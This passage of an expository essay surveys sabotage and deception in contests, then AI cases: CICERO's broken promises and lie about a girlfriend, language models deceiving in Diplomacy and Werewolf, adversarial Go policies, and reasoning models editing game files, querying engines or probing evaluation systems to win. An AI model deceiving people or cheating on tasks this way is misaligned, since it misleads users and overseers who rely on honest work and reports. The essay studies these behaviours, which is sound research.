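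Judo provides a test of whether people sabotage rivals more when the punishment is lighter. Referees penalise fighters who block attacks unfairly, for example by bending back an opponent's fingers. A fighter's first penalty used to give the opponent a small score, but from 2009 it brought only a warning. Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter studied 1,422 fights from the 2007 and 2009 world championships in *Sabotage in tournaments* (2012). Between the two championships, the share of fighters with no penalties fell from 66.3% to 42.3%, and the average number of penalties per fighter rose from 0.46 to 0.99. Fighters also received more penalties against higher-ranked opponents, which fits the theory that saboteurs target the most able rivals.

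The judo results are less clear than they look, because the penalties also cover passive fighting and leaving the contest area, which are hardly sabotage in the ordinary sense. Referees may also have given the first penalty more readily once it had no direct consequence. The share of fighters with two or more penalties rose from 10% to 30%, even though later penalties had the same consequences as before. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that fighters committed the first offence early and then needed to commit more.

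Contestants can also sabotage rivals by judging their work unfairly. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2019), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests with Ability Heterogeneous Agents*, examined 38 million ratings that about 75,000 people gave one another's work in 511 contests. They estimate that strategic rating might have affected the outcome of up to 12% of the contests, and 25% of the close ones. Those figures include self-promotion as well as marking down rivals.

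### Penalties, detection and flatter prizes

In the example above, an expected fine of 2.5 per unit of sabotage would change the condition to 5 = 5s + 2.5, which halves sabotage to 0.5, and an expected fine of 5 would end it. If referees catch only half of all sabotage, the actual fine must be twice as large to have the same effect.

Evidence from sport on whether enforcement deters fouls is mixed. Del Corral and colleagues describe studies of North American ice hockey in which an extra referee did not reduce recorded fouls. The extra referee may have deterred nobody, or players may have committed fewer fouls while the referees noticed a larger share of them. In English football, a 1998 rule made a tackle from behind punishable by a sending-off. Sendings-off did not increase, but cautions for lesser offences did, so players may have switched to fouls with a smaller penalty.

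Contestants can also punish one another. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe experiments in which the threat of retaliation deterred sabotage if players could identify the saboteur and would meet again. But retaliation can provoke more retaliation, and in one experiment the destruction escalated. Hiding the rankings during a contest is a less risky way to discourage sabotage, since nobody then knows whom to target. In another experiment, hiding them also led players to work harder in the early rounds.

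Harbring and Irlenbusch changed only the description of the game. When they called the destructive choice "sabotage" and the players an employer and employees, average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1. Most of the drop came under flat pay, where players had little to gain from sabotage and it fell from 5.7 to 2.3. With a prize at stake, it fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

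Letting the students exchange messages worked better, and sabotage fell to 4.4. Groups that could talk often agreed on flat pay and used it in 60% of rounds, compared with 29% for groups that couldn't. In the standard model, flat pay removes the reason to work as well as the reason to sabotage, but the students who could talk worked harder than those who couldn't. The benefit disappeared in the last round, so it probably depended on the students expecting to play together again.

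Theoretical work also supports flat pay in teams. Bose, Pal and Sappington (2010) show in *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* that committing to pay all team members equally, even if some contribute more than others, removes their incentive to sabotage one another in the hope of a better pay scheme.

Dugar and Kamei (2025), in *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics*, tested whether workers themselves prefer flatter prizes when they are at risk of sabotage. They recruited 630 vegetable packers in West Bengal, India, to pack tomatoes in groups of three. The flattest of the main schemes paid the winner 600 rupees and the other two 400 each. The steepest paid the same total, with 1,000 for the winner and 200 for each of the others. Depending on the group, either an outside expert or the workers' peers counted the tomatoes and rated the packing. Peers could sabotage one another by reporting a low count or giving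 a poor rating.

When peers did the scoring, sabotage rose sharply with the pay gap, and most workers chose the flatter of the two pay schemes they had tried. Nearly all of them chose the steeper one when the expert did the scoring, so they seem not to have minded competition or unequal pay as long as their rivals couldn't interfere with the result. In a further test with peer scoring, Dugar and Kamei increased the total prize money in the steep scheme, and workers still avoided it.

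## Deceiving an opponent within the rules

Sabotage usually breaks the rules of a contest, but many games allow deception, which means causing another agent to believe something false in order to gain from it. Chess offers little opportunity for deception because both players see the whole board. In poker, players hide their cards, and a program whose only goal is to win chips will bluff even though that goal doesn't involve the opponent's beliefs.

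### How often to bluff

Suppose two players each put one chip into a pot. One of them, the bettor, privately draws a card that is equally likely to be a sure winner or a sure loser. The bettor can either check, and the stronger hand takes the pot, or bet one more chip. If the bettor bets, the other player, the caller, can either fold and give up the pot or match the bet, and then the stronger hand takes everything. Ferguson and Ferguson solve this game for antes and bets of any size in *The Endgame in Poker*.

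The bettor should always bet with a winning card, because betting can't lose and may win an extra chip. The harder decision is how often to bet with a losing one. Let *x* be the share of bets that are bluffs. A caller who matches the bet wins three chips (the pot and the bet) if it is a bluff, and loses one if it isn't. Compared with folding, calling therefore gains an average of

3x − (1 − x) = 4x − 1

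This is zero when x = 1/4. If fewer than a quarter of bets are bluffs, the caller should always fold, and the bettor's winning cards never earn more than the pot. If more than a quarter are bluffs, the caller should always call, and the bluffs lose money. At exactly a quarter, calling and folding are equally good for the caller, and the bettor does best by bluffing once for every three bets with a winning card. Because winning and losing cards are equally common here, the bettor should bet with every winning card and a third of the losing ones.

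The caller's best strategy follows in the same way. A bettor with a losing card wins nothing by checking. A bluff wins two chips if the caller folds and loses one if the caller calls. If the caller folds with probability *f*, a bluff therefore gains an average of 2*f* − (1 − *f*) = 3*f* − 1 chips. Folding a third of the time brings this average to zero, so the bettor does no better by bluffing than by checking.

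The table shows the bettor's average profit per hand, in chips.

| Bettor's policy | Caller always folds | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluff | 0 | 0.50 |
| Bluff with every losing card | 1 | 0 |
| Bluff with a third of losing cards | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Never bluffing and always bluffing both earn nothing against a caller who works out the bettor's policy. Bluffing a third of the time earns a third of a chip whatever the caller does. The bluffs themselves only break even against a good caller, but they raise the bettor's overall earnings because the caller now has to call two bets in three, including those made with strong hands.

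After a bet, a caller who knows this policy correctly believes there is a 75% chance that the bettor holds a winning card, and only the individual bluff is misleading. The bettor has no wish to mislead or hurt anyone and would be just as happy to win the same chips from a machine.

### Kuhn poker

The same numbers appear in a well-known game with three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Kuhn found all its optimal strategies in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*. Each player puts in one chip and draws a card. The first player can pass or bet one chip. After a pass, the second player can pass or bet, and the first can respond to a bet.

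After a pass, the second player should always bet with a 3 and bet with a 1 a third of the time. The first player may open by betting with a 3 as often as they like, as long as they open by betting with a 1 a third as often. Both rules give one bluff for every three strong bets. A player who bluffs with the 1 can expect a call two times in three, as in the simpler game.

The first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, which Kuhn attributed to having to act first. This player can play optimally without ever bluffing, but only by always passing on the first turn, even with a 3. Passing with a 3 hides a strong card, so it is about as deceptive as a bluff. The second player has only one optimal strategy, and it includes bluffing.

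Neither player should bluff if the bet is twice the ante. A player with the 1 is equally likely to be facing the 2 or the 3. An opponent with the 3 always calls, and the bluffer loses two chips. Even if an opponent with the 2 always folds, the bluff wins only the two chips in the pot. So whether the same desire for chips leads to bluffing depends on the size of the bet.

Programs trained to win games have learned to deceive their opponents. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes how Pluribus, a poker program, bluffed people into folding, and how AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, distracted opponents by sending forces to places it wasn't going to attack.

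### CICERO's promises

A bluff in poker puts chips at risk, but players in the board game Diplomacy can deceive each other just by talking. Seven players fight over a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins outright. Before each move the players negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once. Nothing binds them to keep their promises. A player usually can't advance without another's support, so everyone needs allies whom they may later have to attack.

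Meta's program CICERO was the first to play this game at a human level, and Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, explain how it worked. A planning module predicted what the other players would do, given the board and the conversation so far. It assumed that each player wanted to do well but would stay fairly close to how people usually play, so it looked for policies that maximised

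expected value − λ × distance from human play

where λ sets how strongly human habits count. The module then chose CICERO's own best move, along with a plausible move by the other player that would help CICERO. It passed this pair of moves, called an intent, to a language model trained on nearly 13 million messages from human games, which wrote a message to match. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, didn't fit the plan or were bad strategy. CICERO revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest version.

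In 40 online games against 82 people, CICERO's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues said they had made it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They based its messages on the move it intended to make. They taught it which messages went with which moves using only exchanges in which an automatic lie detector judged the player truthful.

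CICERO's designers didn't require it to be open, though. One filter removed messages that would lower the expected value of its plan, such as a warning to the player it was about to attack. Noam Brown, one of its makers, said in Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* that "deception exists on a spectrum" and that the filters removed only the most extreme kinds. Earlier versions had lied more and played worse. So honesty was partly a way of winning, but the designers had worked this out, and CICERO couldn't switch off the filters when a lie would have helped it win.

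Park and colleagues found conduct in the game transcripts that the original paper had not reported. One of CICERO's makers had said that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. In one game, playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England that it would defend the North Sea, and then told Germany that England believed it. It had planned the attack before making the promise, so it could not have simply changed its mind afterward. In another game, CICERO broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and said it had expected Russia to attack. After a ten-minute outage, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

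These examples refute the claim that CICERO never betrayed anyone, but they don't show how often it did, and its design suggests more mundane explanations for some of them. CICERO planned its conversations only for the current turn. Its intents for later turns came from a model that imitated human players, so a false promise about the future may have been an imitation of what people say at that point in a game. Experts also judged that about 7% of its unfiltered messages didn't fit its plan. The controls on honesty covered only moves on the board, so they didn't apply to its message about a girlfriend. Whatever the cause of a false promise, a player who leaves a border undefended because of it still loses the border. Park and colleagues would call all of this deception, because their definition requires only a regular pattern of producing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the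 truth.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often CICERO and human players broke commitments in 24 new games. The players knew that a bot was taking part. CICERO won 20 of the games and broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to one another. These figures are rough, because only about half the broken commitments that the automatic detector flagged were real.

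People nevertheless marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies, twice the share for messages from other people. But they were bad judges, since the senders had admitted lying in only five of the 162 human messages marked as lies. People also lied more often to CICERO, in about 5% of their messages to it compared with 2% of their messages to each other.

Communication of any kind may have contributed little to CICERO's success. When Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of CICERO play one another, the best form of communication added 0.2 supply centres to a player's result, while playing as France, the easiest country, instead of Russia added 2.8.

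### Language models that negotiate and hide their roles

CICERO needed special training, but general language models can now play these games from a written description of the rules. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, tracked the promises of four models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises and another checked them against the next set of orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises, Kimi K2 broke 51.2%, and the other two models were in between.

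Those rates are far higher than CICERO's, but Duffy and colleagues counted broken promises as a share of promises, whereas Wongkamjan and colleagues counted them as a share of all messages. Many broken promises may also have been mistakes, because a promise counted as broken if the model simply failed to act on it. The models kept most promises to stay neutral, which require only doing nothing, but broke 66–76% of promises to support another player's units. Support orders are hard to write, and models often get them wrong. The game rejected 6–14% of all orders as invalid.

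In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled 1,864 Diplomacy messages from several models and judged that over 98% matched the sender's stated objectives. This doesn't contradict Duffy and colleagues, because a message can match a player's objectives and still make a promise that the player breaks.

In a separate test, Duffy and colleagues told models playing Turkey to win over six hostile players, all run by Mistral Small, a small model, and told them which method to use. Lying and sincere apology both worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and a fake administrator's command inserted into the message succeeded 31% of the time. The fake command is manipulation, since it exploits a weakness in the listener and gives no reason to cooperate. Because the researchers ordered the models to lie, the test measures how well lying works,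 not how willing the models are to lie.

Games with hidden roles give some players a reason to deceive. In Among Us, a few impostors secretly kill crewmates, who meet to discuss whom to eject. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-only games with copies of Llama 3.2. A second model classified 91.2% of the deceptive remarks as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal talk, and 2.2% as outright falsehoods. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, but no kind of deception predicted who won.

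Milkowski and Weninger suggest that training had taught the model to avoid plain falsehoods but not to avoid being vague. That is plausible, but vagueness was also the main type among crewmates, who had no murders to hide. Some of it may therefore be how Llama 3.2 talks. Stronger models may deceive better. *Lies We Can See* (2026) describes an earlier study of a murder game called Hoodwinked, in which stronger models deceived more effectively, mainly because they argued more persuasively.

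Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, looked for verbal signs of deception in 5,404 public remarks that twelve Chinese-speaking models made during 150 games of Werewolf, a similar game in which hidden wolves eliminate villagers. Wolves used more words expressing both certainty and uncertainty than villagers did, and their language was less aggressive. Word counts also made wolves seem more emotional, but almost entirely because of one Chinese word meaning "too".

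Five other models classified speakers as wolves or villagers from a single remark, and were right 60.8–70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nobody checked whether any remark was true. Wolves can tell the truth and villagers can be mistaken. Wolves also know who their teammates are, which could change how they talk even when they aren't lying.

### Deceiving people who haven't agreed to play

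Poker and Werewolf players expect to be deceived and are allowed to deceive in return. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), which trained a model to play Werewolf, calls such bluffing "fundamentally different from real-world deception". People do seem to keep the two separate, and many good poker players are honest at work. A language model that lies as a werewolf may likewise be playing its assigned role. But the paper also says developers should ensure that the skill stays within games, which would be unnecessary if it stayed there on its own.

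Agreeing to play a game doesn't mean agreeing to every deception during it. CICERO's opponents had accepted that other players might lie about their moves. The website told users that it took part in AI research, but nobody told the players that there was an AI in their game (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). The researchers withheld this because they wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as human, and because some players in earlier experiments had tried to identify the bot to attack it. They told everyone afterwards and asked permission to publish the conversations. The girlfriend story is worse than a false promise to defend the North Sea because the players had not agreed to be deceived about whether CICERO was human.

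For a maximiser that cares only about chips, consent matters only if it changes what deception earns. Suppose the caller in the one-card game has never heard of bluffing and believes every bet means a winning card. This caller always folds, so the bettor should bluff with every losing card and will make one chip per hand, three times as much as against a good player. Ferguson and Ferguson mention games in which one player doesn't know all the rules, and give the example of a casino where someone spied on the cards through a hole in the ceiling. Spying is cheating, unlike bluffing, but someone who doesn't know a game is going on can defend themselves no better than a player who doesn't know they are being spied on.

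Poker players rarely punish a bluff, but a deceived customer may sue or take their business elsewhere. Suppose each bluff against the trusting caller carries an expected fine. A successful bluff wins a pot of two chips, so a fine of more than two chips would stop the bettor from bluffing at all. The calculation that favors bluffing in poker therefore also favors deceiving outsiders, but only when they are trusting enough, or unlikely enough to find out, for the expected gain to exceed the expected penalty.

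Language models aren't simple chip-maximisers, so their skill at deceiving needs to be considered separately from their motive. The skill probably carries over from games to other settings. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote itself notes after each game and built up a set of deceptive strategies in ordinary language, and warns that the same method could produce deceptive prompts for use outside games. Park and colleagues also describe a case in which GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment to get a person's help with an online test meant to keep out bots. That person hadn't agreed to any game. A single case can't show how common such behaviour is.

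It is harder to say whether the motive carries over. If Milkowski and Weninger are right about why Llama 3.2 avoided outright lies, habits from ordinary training carried over into a game where lying was allowed. The reverse could then happen too, and a model rewarded for winning at Werewolf might become less honest elsewhere.

The hidden-role experiments can't show whether a model would also deceive someone who hadn't agreed to a game, because every player in them is playing under rules that allow deception. A direct test would give one model the same incentive to mislead two people, only one of whom had agreed to a game. Simulated markets are somewhat closer to this test, since a supplier negotiating a price hasn't agreed to let the buyer lie.

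## Winning by acting outside the game

The rules of poker allow bluffing. A program that can also reach the computer running the game, or the people in charge of it, has ways to win that don't depend on playing well. Whether it uses them depends on which actions it can take and how well it can predict their results.

### Three chess programs with the same goal

Suppose three programs each play one game against a much stronger engine, and each does whatever gives it the best chance of winning. The first can only make legal moves. The second can also change settings on the computer that runs both players. The third can do both and also message the organisers. The numbers in the table are invented.

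| Action | Chance of winning | Programs that can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Play the best legal moves | 2% | All three |
| Slow the opponent down | 54% | Second and third |
| Ask the organisers for a weaker opponent | 31% | Third |
| Slow the opponent down and blame a fault | 81% | Third |

A slowed opponent loses 90% of the time, but the organisers have a 40% chance of noticing and awarding the opponent the game, so the program's chance of winning is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. A false explanation reduces the risk of detection to 10%, which raises the chance of winning to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If the program instead asks for a weaker opponent, the organisers agree half the time. It then wins 60% of the time if they agree and 2% if they refuse, so its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 31%.

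The first program therefore plays chess, the second sabotages its opponent, and the third sabotages its opponent and lies about it. All three have the same goal, and it is a modest one, since a single game has a maximum of one win. In general, if an action set B contains everything in a smaller set A, then

max EU over B ≥ max EU over A

because the agent can always ignore the extra options. The inequality doesn't say that the new best action is harmful. If the organisers caught tampering 99 times in 100 and never believed the excuse, tampering would win only 0.9% of games. The second program would go back to playing chess, and the third would ask for a weaker opponent.

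The second program also has to be able to predict that slowing the opponent down would help. An ordinary chess engine constantly affects its computer by using memory and processor time that another program might need. But its search compares only chess positions, so it can't choose a move because of that effect. Trial and error can produce the same behaviour without such a prediction if the scoring rewards that behaviour.

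### A five-in-a-row program that crashed its opponents

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes a 1997 five-in-a-row tournament, played on an infinitely large board, between programs entered by students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin. Most of the programs searched through possible moves, but one was a neural network produced by simulated evolution, which tries many variants and breeds from those that score best. The network took in the board and output the coordinates of its next move in a format that allowed enormous numbers.

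An evolved program won many games by immediately moving to a very distant square. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the game.

The network's input was the board, and nothing in the account suggests that it represented an opponent, let alone an opponent's memory. Its actions were as limited as a chess engine's, because it could only name a square. The Utrecht blog post on chess programs argued that a program limited to the game can't step outside it. That is true of what the program can plan, but other software has to process its moves as data, so the moves alone may damage a rival's computer.

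Nobody had planted this shortcut for the network to find. The tournament rewarded it by counting a crash as a loss, and an unbounded goal was not involved.

This exploit was found by blind search, so it seems to show what the scoring rule permits rather than any intention in the program. Evolution keeps whatever scores well, and no variant of the network had to foresee a crash. Lehman and colleagues also describe robots that evolved to signal with blue lights while looking for food and avoiding poison. When some robots came to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to shine blue at the poison. Selection could produce this apparent deception without any robot planning to mislead.

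The opponents crashed whether or not the network intended it, but the lack of intention limits what we can infer from the example. Blind search finds an exploit only by trying it and being rewarded, so the people running the search have a chance to notice and change the rules. In one program-repair experiment, a candidate program deleted the files containing the correct answers, which gave it and the other candidates perfect scores. Lehman and colleagues report that researchers eventually stopped this and similar tricks by changing the scoring or banning certain behaviour. A planner that understood its rival's computer could think of the crash beforehand and save it for an important match. The five-in-a-row network shows that an ordinary competition can reward damage to a rival, but not that a more capable program would look for ways to cause it.

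### Go programs with blind spots

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) deliberately looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself, but the researchers trained their programs, called adversaries, against a fixed copy of KataGo. When an adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It could test that network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside it, and during a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

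The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't search ahead. The researchers then blocked that trick and trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into letting it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

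Both adversaries lose to amateurs at Go. Human experts have learned the ring trick and can use it to beat several superhuman programs.

Unlike the five-in-a-row network, these adversaries used a model of their rival, though it predicted only the rival's next move. Each was trying to win one game, so they needed no unbounded goal, and they could win within the rules. The second adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, which shows that learning to beat one particular rival can take much less computing power than becoming a better player. But the researchers gave the adversaries an unusual advantage, a copy of the rival to practise on, and designed the whole training procedure to find its weaknesses. The results therefore don't show that a program trained to play Go well would start looking for flaws in its opponents' play.

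In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against the weakness, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them.

KataGo's developer had already tried the first defence, adding positions from the ring attack to the program's training. The original adversary never beat the improved KataGo, but further training raised the adversary's win rate to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence. A different adversary won 56% of its games against a stronger version from May 2024, even when that version examined 65,536 positions per move.

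For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender could beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but the last attacker still won 42% of games when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, but the ring attack worked on that too.

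Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. People can easily learn to defend against the ring attack, so even a program that is extremely skilled at a game can have simple weaknesses.

### When several optimisers interact

KataGo's losses belong to a wider class of failures that Manheim (2019) set out to classify in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. In these failures, an agent that can do well in some situations damages its own results because of what other agents do. This can happen even when no agent is malicious, because every agent relies on a model of the world that simplifies or leaves out some things, including the behaviour of other agents.

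| Failure | How it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Agents together change a system in a way that at least one of them didn't expect | Two pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars |
| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals get in each other's way | Scientists compete for grants with effort they could have spent on research |
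| Adversarial optimisation | One agent exploits cases that another's model handles badly | A chess engine chooses the openings its opponent plays worst |
| Input spoofing and filtering | One agent gives another false evidence, or hides true evidence | Traders place orders they plan to cancel, to lure others into buying |
| Goal co-option | One agent controls the system another runs on and changes its goal, data or output | An attacker rewrites the reward function of a rival's program |

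Accidental steering can happen without rivalry. Suppose a fish stock collapses if the total catch exceeds 10 tonnes, and three fleets each take 4 tonnes from their own waters. No fleet could cause the collapse alone, and none can see what the others are catching, but together they take 12 tonnes and the stock collapses.

The Go adversaries are a clear case of adversarial optimisation. In Manheim's toy version, the victim picks the option with the highest estimated value, but some estimates are much less reliable than others. An opponent that knows which ones are unreliable can steer the victim towards them, because the highest of several unreliable estimates is likely to be too high. The five-in-a-row players' models had a similar gap. They didn't allow for a move so distant that storing it would use up the players' memory, though the opponent hadn't worked this out.

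Manheim notes that limits on optimisation, such as Taylor's quantilisers, can help stop an agent from exploiting others but don't protect it from being exploited. A chess robot that settles for a good enough result may therefore be safer for its opponents while remaining open to exploitation by them.

Goal co-option differs from the other four because it requires control over the system the rival runs on. Neither the five-in-a-row network nor the Go adversaries had that control, but language models that can edit files sometimes do.

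### Language models that choose between playing and cheating

A language model that operates a computer can read the files available to it, work out what they do and use a shortcut on its first attempt. In the best-known experiment, from 2025, Palisade Research had language models play chess against a stronger opponent. According to *Every Model Cheats* (2026), some reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they act, hacked the game without any encouragement. OpenAI's o3 did so in 88% of runs, while the chat models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only when the researchers nudged them.

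*Winning at All Cost* (Malmqvist, 2025) tested how much the wording of the goal matters, using a simpler game. Three reasoning models read a description of a tic-tac-toe game they were about to lose, because the opponent threatened to complete two lines and the model could block only one. The description listed the possible actions, which included making a move, quitting, and editing the files that controlled the game. Each model then said what it would do. The table shows how often it chose to edit a file.

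| Instruction to the model | o1 | o3-mini | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Aim to win | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Want only to win, and do anything to succeed | 28% | 62% | 36% |
| Be an evil player that aims to win | 11% | 75% | 48% |
| Always find a creative way to win | 63% | 80% | 81% |
| Never consider a move that leads to losing | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The third instruction is closest to the goal of Omohundro's chess robot, and it made cheating much more common than a plain request to win did. But telling a model that it will do anything to succeed also sounds like permission to cheat. The request for creativity, which doesn't mention wanting only to win, had a larger effect on all three models, so they may have been responding mainly to hints about what the user would accept.

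Given the last instruction, the models instead chose to quit 51% to 66% of the time, much like the robot that avoids losing by refusing to play.

Most of the models that cheated planned to change the board. Only about 2% of all the answers involved altering the opponent's program, so even models willing to break the rules seldom chose to interfere with the rival. The models only stated what they would do, since no game existed and Malmqvist ran none of the edits. A model that took the scenario for a puzzle might have chosen differently if it had been running a real computer.

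### Cheating from a winning position

In both of those experiments, the model had little or no chance of winning honestly. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models positions they could win: 30 chess puzzles and 20 Go positions. The opponent was Stockfish, a top chess engine, or KataGo, a Go engine, but the instructions described it as another model's agent in a tournament to evaluate playing ability. Each model had an hour and could restart the game up to six times.

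The opponent's files revealed a service that could evaluate positions and rank moves. The researchers counted it as cheating if a model queried that service or another engine for help, or wrote directly to the game's or opponent's files, even if the attempt failed.

| Model | Games with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% |
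| Kimi K3 | 34% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% |

Models therefore don't need a hopeless position to cheat, or a long horizon, since each had only one game to win. But the figures count both asking for help and tampering as cheating. A player who secretly consults an engine denies the opponent a fair game but doesn't damage the opponent, so Grok 4.7's score of 100% doesn't mean it attacked its rival in every game.

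The figures are also a poor measure of a model's general honesty. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at board games but cheated every time in five of the benchmark's other categories, including creative writing. Phan and colleagues caution that a low score shows only that a model didn't take the opportunities they had planted.

The rates depended heavily on the software that connects a model to its tools. When the researchers replaced each developer's own software with a general-purpose version, Muse Spark 1.3's rate in board games rose from 50% to 94% and GPT-6 Astra's rose from 25% to 58%, while Kimi K3's fell from 31% to 14%. The replacement changed many things at once, so the comparison doesn't show which tools or instructions were responsible.

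Phan and colleagues also repeated a chess test by Goodhart Labs, in which a model plays against Stockfish without being told the opponent's name and can consult a second engine. The original instructions described the test as measuring the model's ability to beat the best chess algorithms. In a second version, the researchers changed one sentence to refer to chess ability "with other players". Each model played 20 games under each version. GPT-6 Astra consulted the second engine in 90% of games under the original wording and 15% under the new one, and Claude Fable 5.1's rate fell from 30% to zero.

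Phan and colleagues think the original wording set an impossible task and made it unclear what the user expected. The models may also have treated "other players" as weaker opponents, although the opponent was the same. Either way, the result fits poorly with an agent that cares only about winning, because help from an engine would have improved its chances under both wordings.

The main chess and Go tests also partly encouraged the shortcut. The instructions told the models to look around the files before their first move and didn't forbid using an engine. Phan and colleagues reply that people rarely list every kind of dishonesty they object to, and that a test of playing ability obviously requires the model to choose its own moves. When they added "Don't cheat!" to the chess instructions, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 stopped cheating. But Muse Spark 1.3 still cheated in 20% of games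 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 87%, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

The reply about blind search is weaker here, because these models can describe the shortcut and the rule against it. In a protein-design test from the same benchmark, Claude Opus 5 wrote that using a colleague's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look at the work, then opened the file in its next action. Trial and error in training could still have contributed, if earlier shortcuts earned rewards and left the model with a habit of taking them. In that case the model would recognise the rule, but its stated reasoning would have little control over what it did.

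Models can also act on systems well outside a game's files. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which all five leading models cheated at least some of the time. One model, given a task that a set-up mistake had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems. The task had no rival, and the institute doesn't believe the models were trying to deceive anyone.

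The institute found that the stronger models in its tests were no more likely to cheat than the weaker ones, and attributes the differences mainly to training. In a comparison that left out the board games, Phan and colleagues found that the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed fewer opportunities to cheat than newer models did, and took fewer of those they noticed. The two findings are compatible because the institute compared leading models with one another, while Phan and colleagues compared two generations. Newer models may cheat more partly because they are better at finding ways to cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5's low rates suggest that developers can train a capable model not to take most of those opportunities.

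## Taking resources from others or trading with them

Unlike an agent whose goal requires a loser, a paperclip-making agent is indifferent to how well its neighbours do. But they may own metal that it could use, which it can either buy or take. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a mathematical model to examine when such an agent would leave a neighbour alone, trade with it or take its resources.

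### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

The model divides the universe into regions, each with a finite number of possible states. At every step the agent chooses an action in each region, and that action and the region's current state together determine its next state. The agent also has a stock of resources to divide among the regions. An action may require resources, use them up, return them or produce new ones. Technology counts as a resource, along with energy and matter, because it lets the agent do things it otherwise couldn't.

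The agent decides when to stop, and only the final state matters to it. Its utility is the sum of the values it puts on the final state of each region:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's states equally. It then has no reason to act there except to get resources for use elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources the agent puts in, plus some more. They give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make but eventually repay it. They proved three theorems about an agent that finds a cheap lunch and can spare the resources to start it.

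According to the first theorem, if the agent is indifferent to the region, at least one of its best plans takes new resources from the region. This result is weak because the agent may have no use for the extra resources, in which case a plan that leaves the region alone is just as good.

The second theorem adds the condition that the extra resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. Under this condition, every best plan takes resources from the region. The proof compares any plan that leaves the region alone with one that takes the cheap lunch and uses the extra resources elsewhere. The second plan is no worse in the region, because the agent is indifferent to what happens there, and it is better elsewhere, so the first plan wasn't the best.

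The third theorem covers an agent that does care about the region. Let Δ be the difference in value between the region's best and worst states, W the value the agent can achieve elsewhere with the region's resources, and W₀ the most it can achieve elsewhere without them. Every best plan takes resources from the region if

W > W₀ + Δ

Caring about a region can therefore protect it only if the agent cares enough to outweigh what the resources are worth elsewhere.

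Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that these theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems also don't specify how much the agent takes, so an agent that collected a little rainwater nobody needed would satisfy all three.

### The Bit Universe

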